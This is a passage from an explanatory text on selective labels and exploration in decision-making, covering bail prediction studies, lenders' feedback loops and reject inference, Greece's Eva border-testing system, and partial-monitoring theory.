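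It does less to counter outside interests. In the consultancy's case, reporting 59 percent for B instead of 70 is enough to make A the favourite and adds only 0.11², or about 0.012, to the expected total score. A client's fee could easily outweigh that unless the government attached a lot of money to the score. The government also has to keep its promise when the draw goes against its preference, which is hard to imagine for a war or a change of currency. Randomising to learn is easier when the decisions are small and numerous, such as which travellers to test for a virus.

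## Bail and loans: outcomes seen on one side of the decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge relies largely on a prediction of what he would do if released, such as miss a court date or commit another crime. If she releases him, the court finds out. If she jails him, he can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have. Likewise, an applicant who is refused a bank loan cannot default on it. These are selective labels, as in the spam folder, but the missing outcomes are harder to recover here. A user can read the mail in a spam folder, whereas a loan that was never made has no repayment record to check.

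### Who is missing from the records

Court files contain no missed dates for defendants who stayed in jail. A model trained on those files as they stand would rate murder suspects as very likely to appear, since most of them were in jail at the time of their hearing. The usual alternative is to train only on released defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that the model then estimates a different quantity from the intended one. If $X$ is what the records show about a defendant, $Y = 1$ means that he fails to appear, and $D = 1$ means that the judge released him, the model estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, but the court wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$.

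The two probabilities differ because judges see things that aren't in the records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Sixty come to the hearing with family members who promise to get them to court. The judge releases those sixty, and 10 percent of them fail to appear. The judge jails the other forty, who came alone, and 40 percent of them would have failed to appear if released. A model trained on the released defendants would give all 100 a risk of 10 percent. If the court relied on it and released everyone, it would expect 10 defendants to miss court, but 22 would.

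Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. If judges release one in four defendants of some type, each released defendant of that type counts as four. This works only if the records contain everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, which is not true for the defendants with families. Judges must also release at least some defendants of every type. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no one in a group is released, there is no one to reweight, and a model's predictions about that group are extrapolated from other people.

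### Letting an algorithm tighten a lenient judge's decisions

Some judges are more lenient than others, so a defendant whom one judge jails might have gone home if he had come before another. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used these differences to compare algorithms with judges without guessing any missing outcomes. Their method, called contraction, has four steps:

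1. Find the most lenient judge and take all of her cases.
2. Rank the defendants she released by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Move the riskiest of them to jail, one by one, until the share still free equals the release rate of some stricter judge.
4. Count the failures among those still free, divide by all of the lenient judge's cases, and compare the result with the stricter judge's rate.

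The algorithm jails only people whom the judge released, so every outcome needed for the count is on file. In a made-up example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter judge releases 750 of another 1,000. The algorithm jails 150 of the 900, and 60 of those 150 had failed to appear.

| | Released, of 1,000 | Failed to appear | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 13.5% |
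| Stricter judge | 750 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 750 | 75 | 7.5% |

The failure rate's denominator is all cases, so any judge can lower it by jailing more people, and can reach zero by jailing everybody. Comparing failure rates is therefore fair only when release rates are equal, as in the last two rows.

Most importantly, the method assumes that cases are assigned to judges as if at random. If the lenient judge sat in a court that handled mostly shoplifting, her 1,000 defendants would be safer than the stricter judge's, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. The method also assumes that defendants behave the same way whichever judge releases them. That would be false if, for example, only the stricter judge ordered phone reminders before each hearing.

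Another limitation is that contraction keeps in jail all 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. An algorithm working alone at a 75 percent release rate would pick its own 250 people to jail, and might well release some of those 100. The last row of the table therefore describes a lenient judge with an algorithm checking her releases. It describes the algorithm alone only if the two agree about whom to jail first. The method also cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, which limits its use in studying whether courts could jail far fewer people.

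### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas on a large scale in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records of 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges released nearly three-quarters of them. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, and tested it on cases left out of the training data. Judges released almost half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

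To compare judges, the researchers sorted them into fifths by leniency and compared those working in the same place at around the same time. Stricter judges had fewer failures, but many of the extra defendants they jailed had low predicted risk. Starting from the most lenient fifth and jailing more people in order of predicted risk, highest first, the algorithm could have matched the stricter judges' reduction in failures while jailing about half as many extra people. Jailing as many extra people as the stricter judges did would have made the reduction about three-quarters larger.

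The study is better known for a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear, the outcome that the algorithm predicts. The researchers had no outcomes for defendants whom the judges jailed and the algorithm would release, so they estimated them from released defendants with similar records. Such estimates can be wrong, as in the example of the 100 defendants with identical files. The comparison between judges uses only recorded outcomes, so it is stronger evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do, though it supports a narrower claim.

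Judges may also have aims that the algorithm doesn't take into account. A judge might release a single mother with a 30 percent risk of missing court and jail a man with a 25 percent risk, because jailing the mother would send her children into care. This looks like a mistake if failure to appear is the only measure. Kleinberg and colleagues call the problem *omitted-payoff bias*. An algorithm can look better than a human decision-maker because the comparison counts only one of the human's aims. The problem is smaller in New York than in most states, since the law there required judges to consider only flight risk. The researchers also checked some other possible aims and found that the simulated policy reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities in jailing. They could not check aims involving children, jobs or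 anything else missing from the data.

### Could a reasonable judge have made these decisions?

The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalyzed the same New York data with a test by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows judges to have their own preferences and private information. A judge who predicts risk accurately and jails everyone above a cutoff of her choosing releases only people below it. The people she releases from one group therefore can't have a higher average risk than the people she jails from another, unless she deliberately applies different cutoffs to the two groups.

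The risk of the defendants a judge jails is unknown, but the outcomes of more lenient judges' decisions can set an upper limit on it. Suppose that a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants charged with theft, and 6 of them fail to appear. A more lenient colleague releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 10 fail to appear. Even if all 10 defendants the colleague jailed would have failed to appear, the total would be 20 out of 100. At most 14 of the 40 defendants the first judge jailed, or 35 percent, would then have failed to appear. If half of the people she releases on drug charges fail to appear, her risk cutoff for jailing would have to be at least 50 percent for drug charges and at most 35 percent for theft, so no single cutoff could explain her decisions, even if she also judged risk by what she noticed in the courtroom.

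Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes of this kind, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The figure is a minimum because the test detects only outright contradictions. The figure also depends on which differences between defendants the analyst allows judges to consider. If a judge has a reason to treat theft and drug charges differently, the example is no longer a contradiction.

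### Three answers from the same two judges

Contraction compares an algorithm with judges, but a court may also want to know how many defendants would fail to appear if it released them all. The data on the two judges in the table can yield very different estimates, depending on what the analyst assumes.

With random assignment and no further assumptions, the data give only a range. The lenient judge saw 135 failures and jailed 100 people, so between 135 and 235 of the 1,000 defendants would have failed if all had been released. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive ranges like this for many judges and several possible outcomes, and train classifiers to do well despite the remaining uncertainty. They treat the judge as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects who goes free but is otherwise unrelated to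 the defendant's behaviour.

They also give the condition for an exact answer. With two judges, the formula divides the difference in their failure rates by the difference in their release rates:

$$\frac{0.135 - 0.100}{0.90 - 0.75} \approx 0.23.$$

This is the failure rate of the extra people whom the lenient judge releases. It applies to all defendants only if the gap between the judges' release rates is unrelated to a defendant's unrecorded risk. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, and the example shows why. A rate of 23 percent means about 233 failures among 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge saw 135 of these, so 98 of the 100 people she jailed would have had to fail if released, which is implausibly many.

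Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the New York judges in another way. They extend the trend across real judges to estimate the results of a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone. In the table, 13.3 percent of defendants released by the stricter judge failed to appear, compared with 15 percent for the more lenient judge. If the trend continues in a straight line, the rate at full release is about 16 percent. The researchers report that algorithms corrected with such estimates avoid discrimination, as they define it, and predict more accurately. The extrapolation is more believable if some judges already release nearly everyone, since the line then extends only a little beyond the data.

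All these methods rely on judges disagreeing. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, generalizes this point with a model of decision-making and evidence from the screening of job applicants. Noise in human decisions works like a series of small experiments, because people sometimes let through a candidate they would usually reject. An algorithm trained on enough of this noise can correct the humans' biases, but one trained on consistent decisions will copy or worsen them. A court that replaced all its judges with one algorithm would therefore lose the variation that made it possible to check the algorithm.

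### How a lender can shut out good borrowers

Lenders have the same problem and usually retrain their models on the outcomes they see. D'Amour ran into it as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate decisions on very small loans. He could check the model's refusals of borrowers the loan officers had approved, but not its approvals of applicants they had refused. This made it hard to say what the company would gain or lose by lending to more people.

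The damage can build up over time. Suppose a lender makes $20 on each loan that is repaid and loses $80 on each default, so it breaks even when 80 percent of customers repay. Applicants from a certain town repay 90 percent of the time, so lending to them would earn an average of $10 a loan. The lender knows nothing about the town, so it makes ten loans there to find out, and three of the borrowers default. With a true default rate of 10 percent, three or more borrowers out of ten will default about 7 percent of the time. The lender now estimates a repayment rate of 70 percent, expects to lose $10 a loan, and stops lending to anyone from the town. Thousands more people may apply, but none gets a loan, so the lender sees no new outcomes and its estimate stays at 70 percent.

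The lender eventually corrects the opposite mistake. If applicants from another town repay only 70 percent of the time but the first ten all happen to repay, the lender keeps lending there until it sees enough defaults to stop. Over many towns, the lender corrects its optimistic errors but keeps its pessimistic ones. A review of its loan book won't reveal the pessimistic errors, because the book contains only towns where business is good.

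Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that there is no general limit to how wrong this process can go. The paper is mainly about predictions that change people's behaviour, but in this proof behaviour stays the same. Each applicant has one recorded feature $x$, which is 1 for a tenth of applicants and −1 for the rest, and every applicant would repay. The model has one parameter $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum $B$. Its predicted probability of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, and the lender accepts anyone for whom $\theta x$ is at least 0.

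If the lender could see all outcomes, the best-fitting value would be $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a 50 percent chance of repaying and accepts them all. But a lender that starts with any $\theta$ above 0 accepts only the tenth with $x = 1$. They all repay, and a higher $\theta$ fits them better, so retraining raises $\theta$ to its maximum, $B$. If $B$ is 5, the model gives the other nine-tenths less than a 1 percent chance of repaying, though all of them would repay. The error grows without limit as $B$ increases.

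The example uses a contrived model that can't raise its prediction for one group without lowering it for the other, so even with full data it can only reach a poor compromise. The proof shows how bad the results of retraining on accepted cases can be, but not how often banks get such results. It does rule out any general guarantee that a lender will reach the right model by retraining often enough.

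Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a remedy. For accepted applicants, training uses the real outcomes. For refused applicants, it uses nearly the worst loss consistent with a range from $l$ to $u$ for their probability of repaying. They prove that for a common type of linear model, each round of retraining ends within a distance of

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)(u-l)\big]$$

from the model that full data would have produced. Here $O$ is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for refused ones, $R$ limits the size of the inputs, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The bound is tight if the lender refuses few people or already knows a good deal about those it refuses. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. A lender that knows nothing about the people it refuses has to use a range from 0 to 1, and then the guarantee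 may be worth very little.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. In the crudest version, the lender uses the model trained on accepted applicants to label the refused ones, then trains on both. In the town with three early defaults, the lender would add, say, 1,000 refused applicants to its data and mark 700 of them as repaying. The estimate would still be 70 percent, which is wrong, but the lender would be much more confident in it because it would appear to rest on 1,010 cases instead of 10.

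To do better, the lender needs outside information. Credit bureaus can show how some refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, although those applicants may not be typical. The overall frequency of the outcome can also help. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses it for cancer, where doctors see results only for the patients they test. In its data on 54,746 younger British women, 51 percent had a mammogram over ten years, and about 3 percent of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Published statistics put the rate among all such women at about 2 percent. If $p$ is the rate among the untested, then $0.51 \times 0.03 + 0.49\,p = 0.02$, so $p$ is about 1 percent. The full method estimates individual risks under this constraint and includes a classic correction by the economist James Heckman as a special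 case. Lenders seldom know the overall rate for loans, because nobody publishes how often applicants would repay if all of them got loans.

When experts all agree, their decisions can stand in for missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. If staff almost never investigated a certain type of call, the researchers recorded those calls as cases in which the child would not have needed to leave home. On the real data this made no difference to overall accuracy, since few calls were so clear-cut. In a partly simulated version with many clear-cut calls, a model trained without the added cases did very badly on those calls, and tests on the investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem. The method assumes that experts are right when they all agree. If loan officers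 all refused applicants from one town out of prejudice, it would record those applicants as people who would have defaulted.

Guessing the missing outcomes can also distort a check for fairness. A bank might want to know whether it approves equal shares of the creditworthy applicants in two ethnic groups, but it doesn't know how many of the applicants it refused were creditworthy. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that naive ways of handling the missing labels do not guarantee fairness, because a model that predicts them may make more mistakes about one group than the other. The paper derives conditions for true fairness that take the model's uncertainty into account.

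The best evidence on reject inference comes from a lender that granted some loans without screening the applicants, which let researchers test inferred outcomes on people like those a scoring model would refuse. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) concluded that inferring the missing outcomes is difficult and has only modest potential to improve a credit model. They found it more useful to correct the model's evaluation, and estimated that a lender could raise profits by about 8 percent by using a corrected performance measure to choose its acceptance rate.

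### Comparing loan officers

A lender with many loan officers can learn from their disagreements, as courts can from those of judges. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British company that made high-cost loans and assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random. They compared lenient and strict examiners to estimate how profitable the borderline applicants were. Immigrants and older people who only just got a loan brought in more long-run profit than other borderline borrowers, which implies that the examiners had been holding them to a higher standard. The bias disappeared when the researchers used the short-term measure by which the company judged its examiners. The examiners had apparently done well by that measure, but it was a poor proxy for long-run profit, and some good applicants were refused loans as a result.

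A trial that randomly gives some decision-makers an AI system's advice provides clearer answers. It can measure the difference in wrongful refusals between decision-makers with and without the advice, even though the number in each group is unknown. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose that officers without the system approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay, while officers with the system approve 650 of another 1,000, of whom 600 repay. Apart from chance differences, the two groups of applicants contain the same number of people who would repay. The officers with the system approved 60 more of these people, so they wrongly refused 60 fewer.

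The trial provides less evidence about letting the system decide alone. Suppose the system would approve 80 of 1,000 applicants whom the officers refused. For each of them, the officers were mistaken if the applicant would have repaid, and the system was mistaken if the applicant would have defaulted. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference between the system's and the officers' mistakes is uncertain by up to 160 per 1,000 applicants. Combining the results of both sets of officers narrows this range, and D'Amour notes that this works better than comparing the system only with the more lenient set, as Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach would.

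### Lending to find out

The most direct remedy is for the lender to accept some applicants it would otherwise refuse because of the model's predictions. In the town where three of the first ten borrowers defaulted, it could accept one in twenty of these applicants. After about 200 applications it would have ten more loans, of which nine should be repaid on average. That would bring the total to 16 repayments out of 20, or 80 percent, and the lender would resume normal lending there. If it always keeps a small chance of accepting such applicants, it will keep collecting the data needed to correct a wrong estimate.

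Lenders can also be more patient at the start. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out the best policy for a decision-maker who wants to profit from later decisions as well as the current one. The policy is lenient at first and grows stricter as outcomes accumulate, because the decision-maker learns less from each extra outcome than from the one before. In the example, a lender that waited for 50 loans before judging the town would wrongly abandon it less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent after ten loans. But waiting loses more money in bad towns. Where only 70 percent repay, 50 loans lose $500 on average and ten lose $100. Repayment also takes months or years to observe, so a real lender may have made many more loans than it planned before the first results arrive.

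Wei's policies did well in experiments on synthetic and real data, but nobody borrowed money in those experiments. When an exploratory loan goes bad, the lender loses money, and the borrower may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Most of the benefit goes to later applicants, and some goes to competing lenders who notice that the town is a good place to do business. A random draw may also give two applicants with identical files different answers, and the one who is refused may reasonably resent it. These drawbacks are easier to accept for small loans near the cutoff, where the lender expects to lose little and is most unsure. They are easier still to accept when exploring means only an extra virus test for a traveller, as at the Greek border.

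Exploration in bail would mean releasing some defendants whom the judge believes to be dangerous. Most of them would benefit, since they would spend the months before trial at home instead of in jail, but if one of them attacked somebody, the victim would have been harmed as a result of data collection they had not agreed to.

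## Coronavirus testing at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with enough laboratory capacity to test about one in six arriving households. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. As with bail and loans, the decision determined whether the outcome was seen, since Greece learned whether travellers were infected only if it tested them. Greece could still explore, though, because an exploratory test put little burden on the traveller, usually a swab and a day or two of isolation.

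*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* describes the system, Eva, which Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built with the Greek government. At least 24 hours before arrival, each household submitted a form giving its country and region of origin, the age group and sex of the person who filled it in, and the place and date of entry. Eva then chose whom to test each day. The people chosen isolated for 24 to 48 hours while a laboratory processed their samples, and Eva used the results in its estimates for later days. It allocated about 5,300 tests a day, and about 2 in 1,000 came back positive.

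Eva estimated risk from only the last 14 days of test results, because infection rates changed quickly. If Greece had tested only the travellers with the highest estimated risk, it would soon have had no recent results from countries with moderate rates, and would have missed an outbreak in one of them. Eva therefore had to divide its tests between exploration and exploitation, which means using existing estimates to find infections. Researchers call this kind of problem a *contextual bandit*, meaning bandit feedback with some facts known about each case before the choice.

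### Estimating infection rates from few positives

Eva first sorted travellers into types, starting with one for each of about 170 countries. Once a week, the team ran a regression that discards weak predictors to find regions whose travellers tested positive more often than their country's estimate implied. If Madrid stood out, for example, Eva split "Spain" into "Madrid" and "the rest of Spain". Age and sex never improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

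The share of positive tests is a poor estimate of a type's infection rate when positives are so rare. On 1 September, according to the team, these raw shares had a larger average squared error than a guess of zero for every country. Eva therefore pulled each type's estimate towards an average across types:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{S}{S+n}\,\bar{r} + \frac{n}{S+n}\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recent tests of that type, $k$ is the number of positives and $\bar{r}$ is the average rate. The strength $S$ is the weight given to the average, measured in tests. Eva fitted both $\bar{r}$ and $S$ to the data, separately for groups of countries under different travel rules. The estimate is close to the average for a type with few tests, and roughly equal to the type's own share of positives for a type with thousands.

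A more complex method would have been harder to trust. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues tried a standard machine-learning model on 67,154 test records, then added one invented positive from one country. The model's estimate for a second country fell by 81 percent, and its estimate for a third rose by 504 percent. Officials used such estimates to decide on travel restrictions, so swings this large could have done serious damage.

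### An index that adds value for uncertainty

The 2025 tutorial *The Gittins Index* describes index policies, which rate each option numerically and choose the one with the highest rating. John Gittins found a rating that makes this policy optimal in the classic bandit problem, but that rating is usually too hard to compute exactly. Eva used an approximation called the optimistic Gittins index.

To see how it works, imagine a rival type whose infection rate is known to be exactly $\lambda$. Eva tests one traveller of the uncertain type, then learns that type's true rate $r$, and from then on tests whichever type has the higher rate. The index is the value of $\lambda$ that makes the two types equally attractive at the start:

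$$\lambda = (1-\gamma)\,\hat{r} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max(r, \lambda)],$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. (The equation printed in the team's preprint has a different last term, apparently by mistake.) If the tests have pinned down $r$, the index is close to the estimate. If $r$ is uncertain, the index is higher, because Eva can take advantage of a rate that turns out high and drop a type whose rate turns out low. One real test reveals far less than the true rate, which is why the index is "optimistic".

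Take two invented types, with an average rate of 2 per 1,000, a strength of 500 and $\gamma = 0.9$:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tests | 9,500 | 125 |
| Positives | 24 | 0 |
| Estimated rate per 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Index per 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The next test goes to type B, although its estimated rate is lower than A's and none of its travellers has tested positive. Type B has had only 125 tests, so there is still about a 4 percent chance that its true rate is above 5 per 1,000, compared with practically no chance for A.

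### Pending results and limits at the ports

Test results take up to two days, so if Eva had simply repeated this calculation, B's index would have stayed the same and Eva would have chosen type B all day. The team therefore had Eva update the estimate immediately with the expected result. Each test assigned to B counts provisionally as 0.0016 of a positive and 0.9984 of a negative. This leaves the estimated rate at 1.6 but reduces the uncertainty. After about 350 tests, B's index falls to 3.0 and Eva starts to test type A as well.

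Provisional updates made a large difference on real data. On 1 September, one country had an estimated rate of 2.89 per 1,000 and another had 0.54. Without the updates, Eva's algorithm would have tested about 30 percent of travellers from the first country and over half of those from the second. With them, it tested nearly everyone from the first and very few from the second.

Each morning, the team also scaled down the counts behind every Eva estimate, typically to between 10 and 50 percent of their size, which made the estimates less certain than the data suggested. It tuned the scaling so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 5 per 1,000 from a rate of 1 per 1,000.

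Each port also had its own daily limit on tests. If Eva used all its tests at a small airport on Germans, who arrived everywhere, it would have none left for a rare type of traveller who might arrive only there. So whenever a type ranked highest on the index, Eva compared the ports where travellers of that type were arriving and took the test from the one with the most tests left. It then picked individuals at random within each type and port.

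After an initial surge, about 40 percent of tests went to travellers whom a policy that only exploited existing estimates would not have tested. Most of these travellers had middling estimated infection rates, so the short-term loss was proportionally smaller. The average estimated infection rate among people Eva tested was about 20 percent lower than it would have been without exploration.

### How many more infections Eva found

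Greece originally planned to test travellers at random. Bastani and colleagues estimate that during August and September random testing would have found 54.1 percent as many infected travellers as Eva did with the same number of tests, which means Eva found about 1.85 times as many. The Nature editorial *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021) gives the advantage as two to four times, but Bastani and colleagues report that range only for Eva's best performance during peak travel.

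The team also compared Eva with three policies that based each traveller's chance of being tested on published figures for their country of origin. Eva found 1.45 times as many infected travellers as the policy based on cases per head, 1.37 times as many as the one based on deaths, and 1.25 times as many as the one based on the share of positive tests.

Nobody ran these other policies, so their results are counterfactual. The team estimated them by *inverse propensity weighting*, a method of off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. Suppose that 1,000 travellers arrive from a high-risk country and 4,000 from a low-risk one. Eva allocates 800 tests to the first group, which find 8 infections, and 200 to the second, which find 1. Random testing with the same 1,000 tests would reach 20 percent of each group. That is a quarter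 of Eva's testing rate in the first group, so the 8 infections become 2, and four times Eva's rate in the second, so the 1 infection becomes 4. The estimate for random testing is therefore 6 infections, compared with Eva's 9.

Eva's records suit this method better than bail records do, because Eva tested some travellers of nearly every type and chose them at random within each type. Border agents chose another 0.6 percent of arrivals at their own discretion, perhaps because someone looked ill, and the team left those out. The calculation still assumes that travellers from the same country are equally likely to be infected whichever port they use, and that Greece would have imposed the same travel restrictions under every policy. It also depends on an estimate of how many people filled in a form but never travelled.

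The estimates are also noisy, since one positive from a rarely tested group can count several times. The figure of 54.1 percent has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, by a deliberately cautious calculation. Two standard deviations either way would put Eva's advantage over random testing between about 1.4 and 2.7 times. That advantage fell to 1.36 times in October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test 31 percent of arrivals instead of 18. Targeting helps less when a larger share of arrivals can be tested. The three policies based on published figures would have found 87 to 92 percent as many infections as Eva that month, with standard deviations of 10 to 12 points, so Eva may have had no real advantage over them.

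None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of exploration. Doing so would require comparing Eva with a version that always tested the types with the highest estimates, but that version would have collected different data and therefore made different estimates. Reweighting is easier for random testing and for the policies based on published figures, because neither depends on Eva's earlier results. The people who designed Eva also produced the published evaluation, and *Nature* called for independent verification of Eva's accuracy.

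### Why published figures were a poor substitute

Other European countries set their travel rules using published figures, which saved them the cost of collecting their own. These figures were a proxy for what mattered, the infection rate among people about to fly to Greece. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta suggest that these travellers were probably younger, richer and more willing to take risks than the people tested in their home countries. Reported cases also typically trailed infections among travellers by nine days. Some figures were plainly wrong. In May, for example, Spain corrected its running total by reporting a large negative number of deaths for one day.

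The team tested whether two weeks of published figures could identify countries with a rate above 5 per 1,000. Given one such country and one with a lower rate, the models ranked them correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time, about as well as a coin toss. This probably understates the value of the figures. The "true" rates in the test were Eva's own noisy estimates, and the team calculated separately that policies based on published figures would have found more infections than random testing.

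### What feedback is worth in theory

*Partial monitoring* is the branch of learning theory that works out how much a decision-maker loses by seeing only some outcomes. In each of $T$ rounds a learner picks an action $a_t$ and the world, or in the worst case an adversary, picks an outcome $o_t$. One table gives the loss $\ell$ for each combination and another gives what the learner sees, which need not include the loss. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action, chosen with hindsight:

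$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell(a_t, o_t) - \ell(a, o_t)\big].$$

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a proof that every such game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes. The class depends on how fast regret grows in the worst case for the best possible learner. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by the price of information:

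| Class | Regret grows like | At 10,000 rounds | Price of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | No learning needed |
| Easy | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | Small |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | about 460 | Heavy |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 10,000 | Not available at any price |

The third column ignores constants, which differ between games, and logarithmic factors.

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the classes with a spam filter that loses 1 point for each wrong guess and never finds out which guesses were wrong. This game is hopeless. They then add a third action, which loses $c$ points and reveals whether the message is spam. If $c$ is zero, the game is trivial because the filter can take that action every time. If $c$ is above zero but no more than half a point, the game is easy. A filter that thinks spam and good mail equally likely expects to lose half a point by guessing, so the third action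 is no worse than a guess, even apart from what the filter learns.

If $c$ is more than half a point, the game is hard, because giving up $c$ points is always worse than making the better guess, and its only benefit is information. If the filter does this $k$ times, its estimate of how common spam is will be off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, and acting on that error for $T$ messages may lose about $T/\sqrt{k}$ points. The total loss, $k + T/\sqrt{k}$, is smallest when $k$ is about $T^{2/3}$, and the regret is then also about $T^{2/3}$.

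One-sided feedback belongs to the easy class. This problem is called "apple tasting", after a packing plant that has to keep bad apples off the market but can check an apple only by tasting it, which makes it unsellable. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives the result, and a rough calculation explains it. Suppose tasting is worse than not tasting by an average of $\Delta$ per apple. The taster needs about $1/\Delta^2$ apples to find this out, and so loses about $1/\Delta$ in total. If $\Delta$ is too small to detect in $T$ rounds, tasting every apple loses only $\Delta T$. The worst case is $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where both losses are about $\sqrt{T}$.

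Regret also grows like $\sqrt{T}$ under full feedback, so one-sided feedback is not much worse in the long run. The number of actions can matter more. According to *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015), regret with $K$ actions grows like $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ under full feedback and $\sqrt{KT}$ under bandit feedback. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, these expressions equal about 215 and 1,000.

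These rates are for the best possible learner, which explores. A learner that stops tasting because it happens to draw a few bad apples can have regret proportional to $T$ even in an easy game, which is why randomly accepting some loan applicants can pay for itself. Experimenting with dismissals would not have helped the Washington school district, because it had no independent check on its ratings whatever it did.

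The theory doesn't give Eva a guarantee. It assumes that the learner sees each result before the next decision, and it compares the learner with one fixed action. Infection rates changed so much over the summer that even the best fixed action might have been poor.

### Whose good the tests served

Eva's objective was to maximize the expected number of infected travellers found, within the limits on tests. It did not account for the inconvenience of a test, illness in Greece or tourism. People living in Greece presumably benefited, because infected visitors in quarantine couldn't infect them. Nobody knows how many illnesses this prevented, since the evaluation covers only the border and most infected visitors probably got through without a test.

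Eva's estimates also helped Greece decide which countries to "grey-list", which meant requiring their travellers to show a negative test before they came. Officials made the final decisions, weighing other considerations too, and grey-listed ten countries in all. Bastani and colleagues compared this with grey-listing the same countries nine days later, when published figures might have prompted it. They estimated that acting early during the peak season kept away additional infected travellers equal to 6.7 percent of the number Eva caught. But grey-listing also cut arrivals from the listed countries by 39 percent after a week. Most of those who stayed at home were healthy, and the estimate doesn't account for their lost holidays or the lost income of Greek hotels.

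WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022) reports that a government official praised Eva in July 2020 for helping to prepare the country to receive visitors from all over the world. Because Greece depended on tourism, this may have been the system's largest benefit, and the objective doesn't include it either.

The travellers whom Eva selected bore the burden of testing and isolation. According to *A Data Driven Reopening*, from USC Marshall, the business school where two of the designers work, they were usually on their way within 24 hours, but the team's own paper gives 24 to 48. At 2 positives per 1,000 tests, Eva tested about 500 people for every infection found, while random testing would have needed about 925. Eva therefore imposed less isolation per infection, but not less in total, because it used every available test. It also concentrated the burden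 on travellers from badly affected countries, where a healthy tourist was almost certain to be tested because of other people's results.

Travellers also gave up some privacy. The designers left out questions that might have been useful but were too intrusive, such as those about occupation. Even so, Bastani and colleagues point out that if only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese region of Gozo on a given day, anybody with the passenger list could work out her test result from records without names. According to *Nature*, it also isn't clear how authorities can obtain consent to use such data.

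### When exploration on people is acceptable

Regret is the sum of losses across everyone, so a policy can have low regret even if a few people bear most of the burden of learning. In the example of types A and B, about 350 travellers from B take tests partly to improve Eva's decisions about later arrivals. Low total regret isn't enough to justify this to them.

Eva's exploratory testing is fairly easy to defend. The tests were brief and medically routine, and Greece's original plan would have imposed them on travellers of every type anyway. The results could affect decisions within days. Some of the team's collaborators at first thought exploratory tests were wasteful. The designers persuaded them with charts of the uncertainty around each estimate, which showed that a type with a moderate estimated rate might actually have a high one.

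Exploration also endangered people in Greece, though less visibly. It used tests that could have gone to travellers with a higher estimated risk, so it let some infected people through. This is defensible because, without exploration, Eva could have missed an outbreak that put the same residents in danger.

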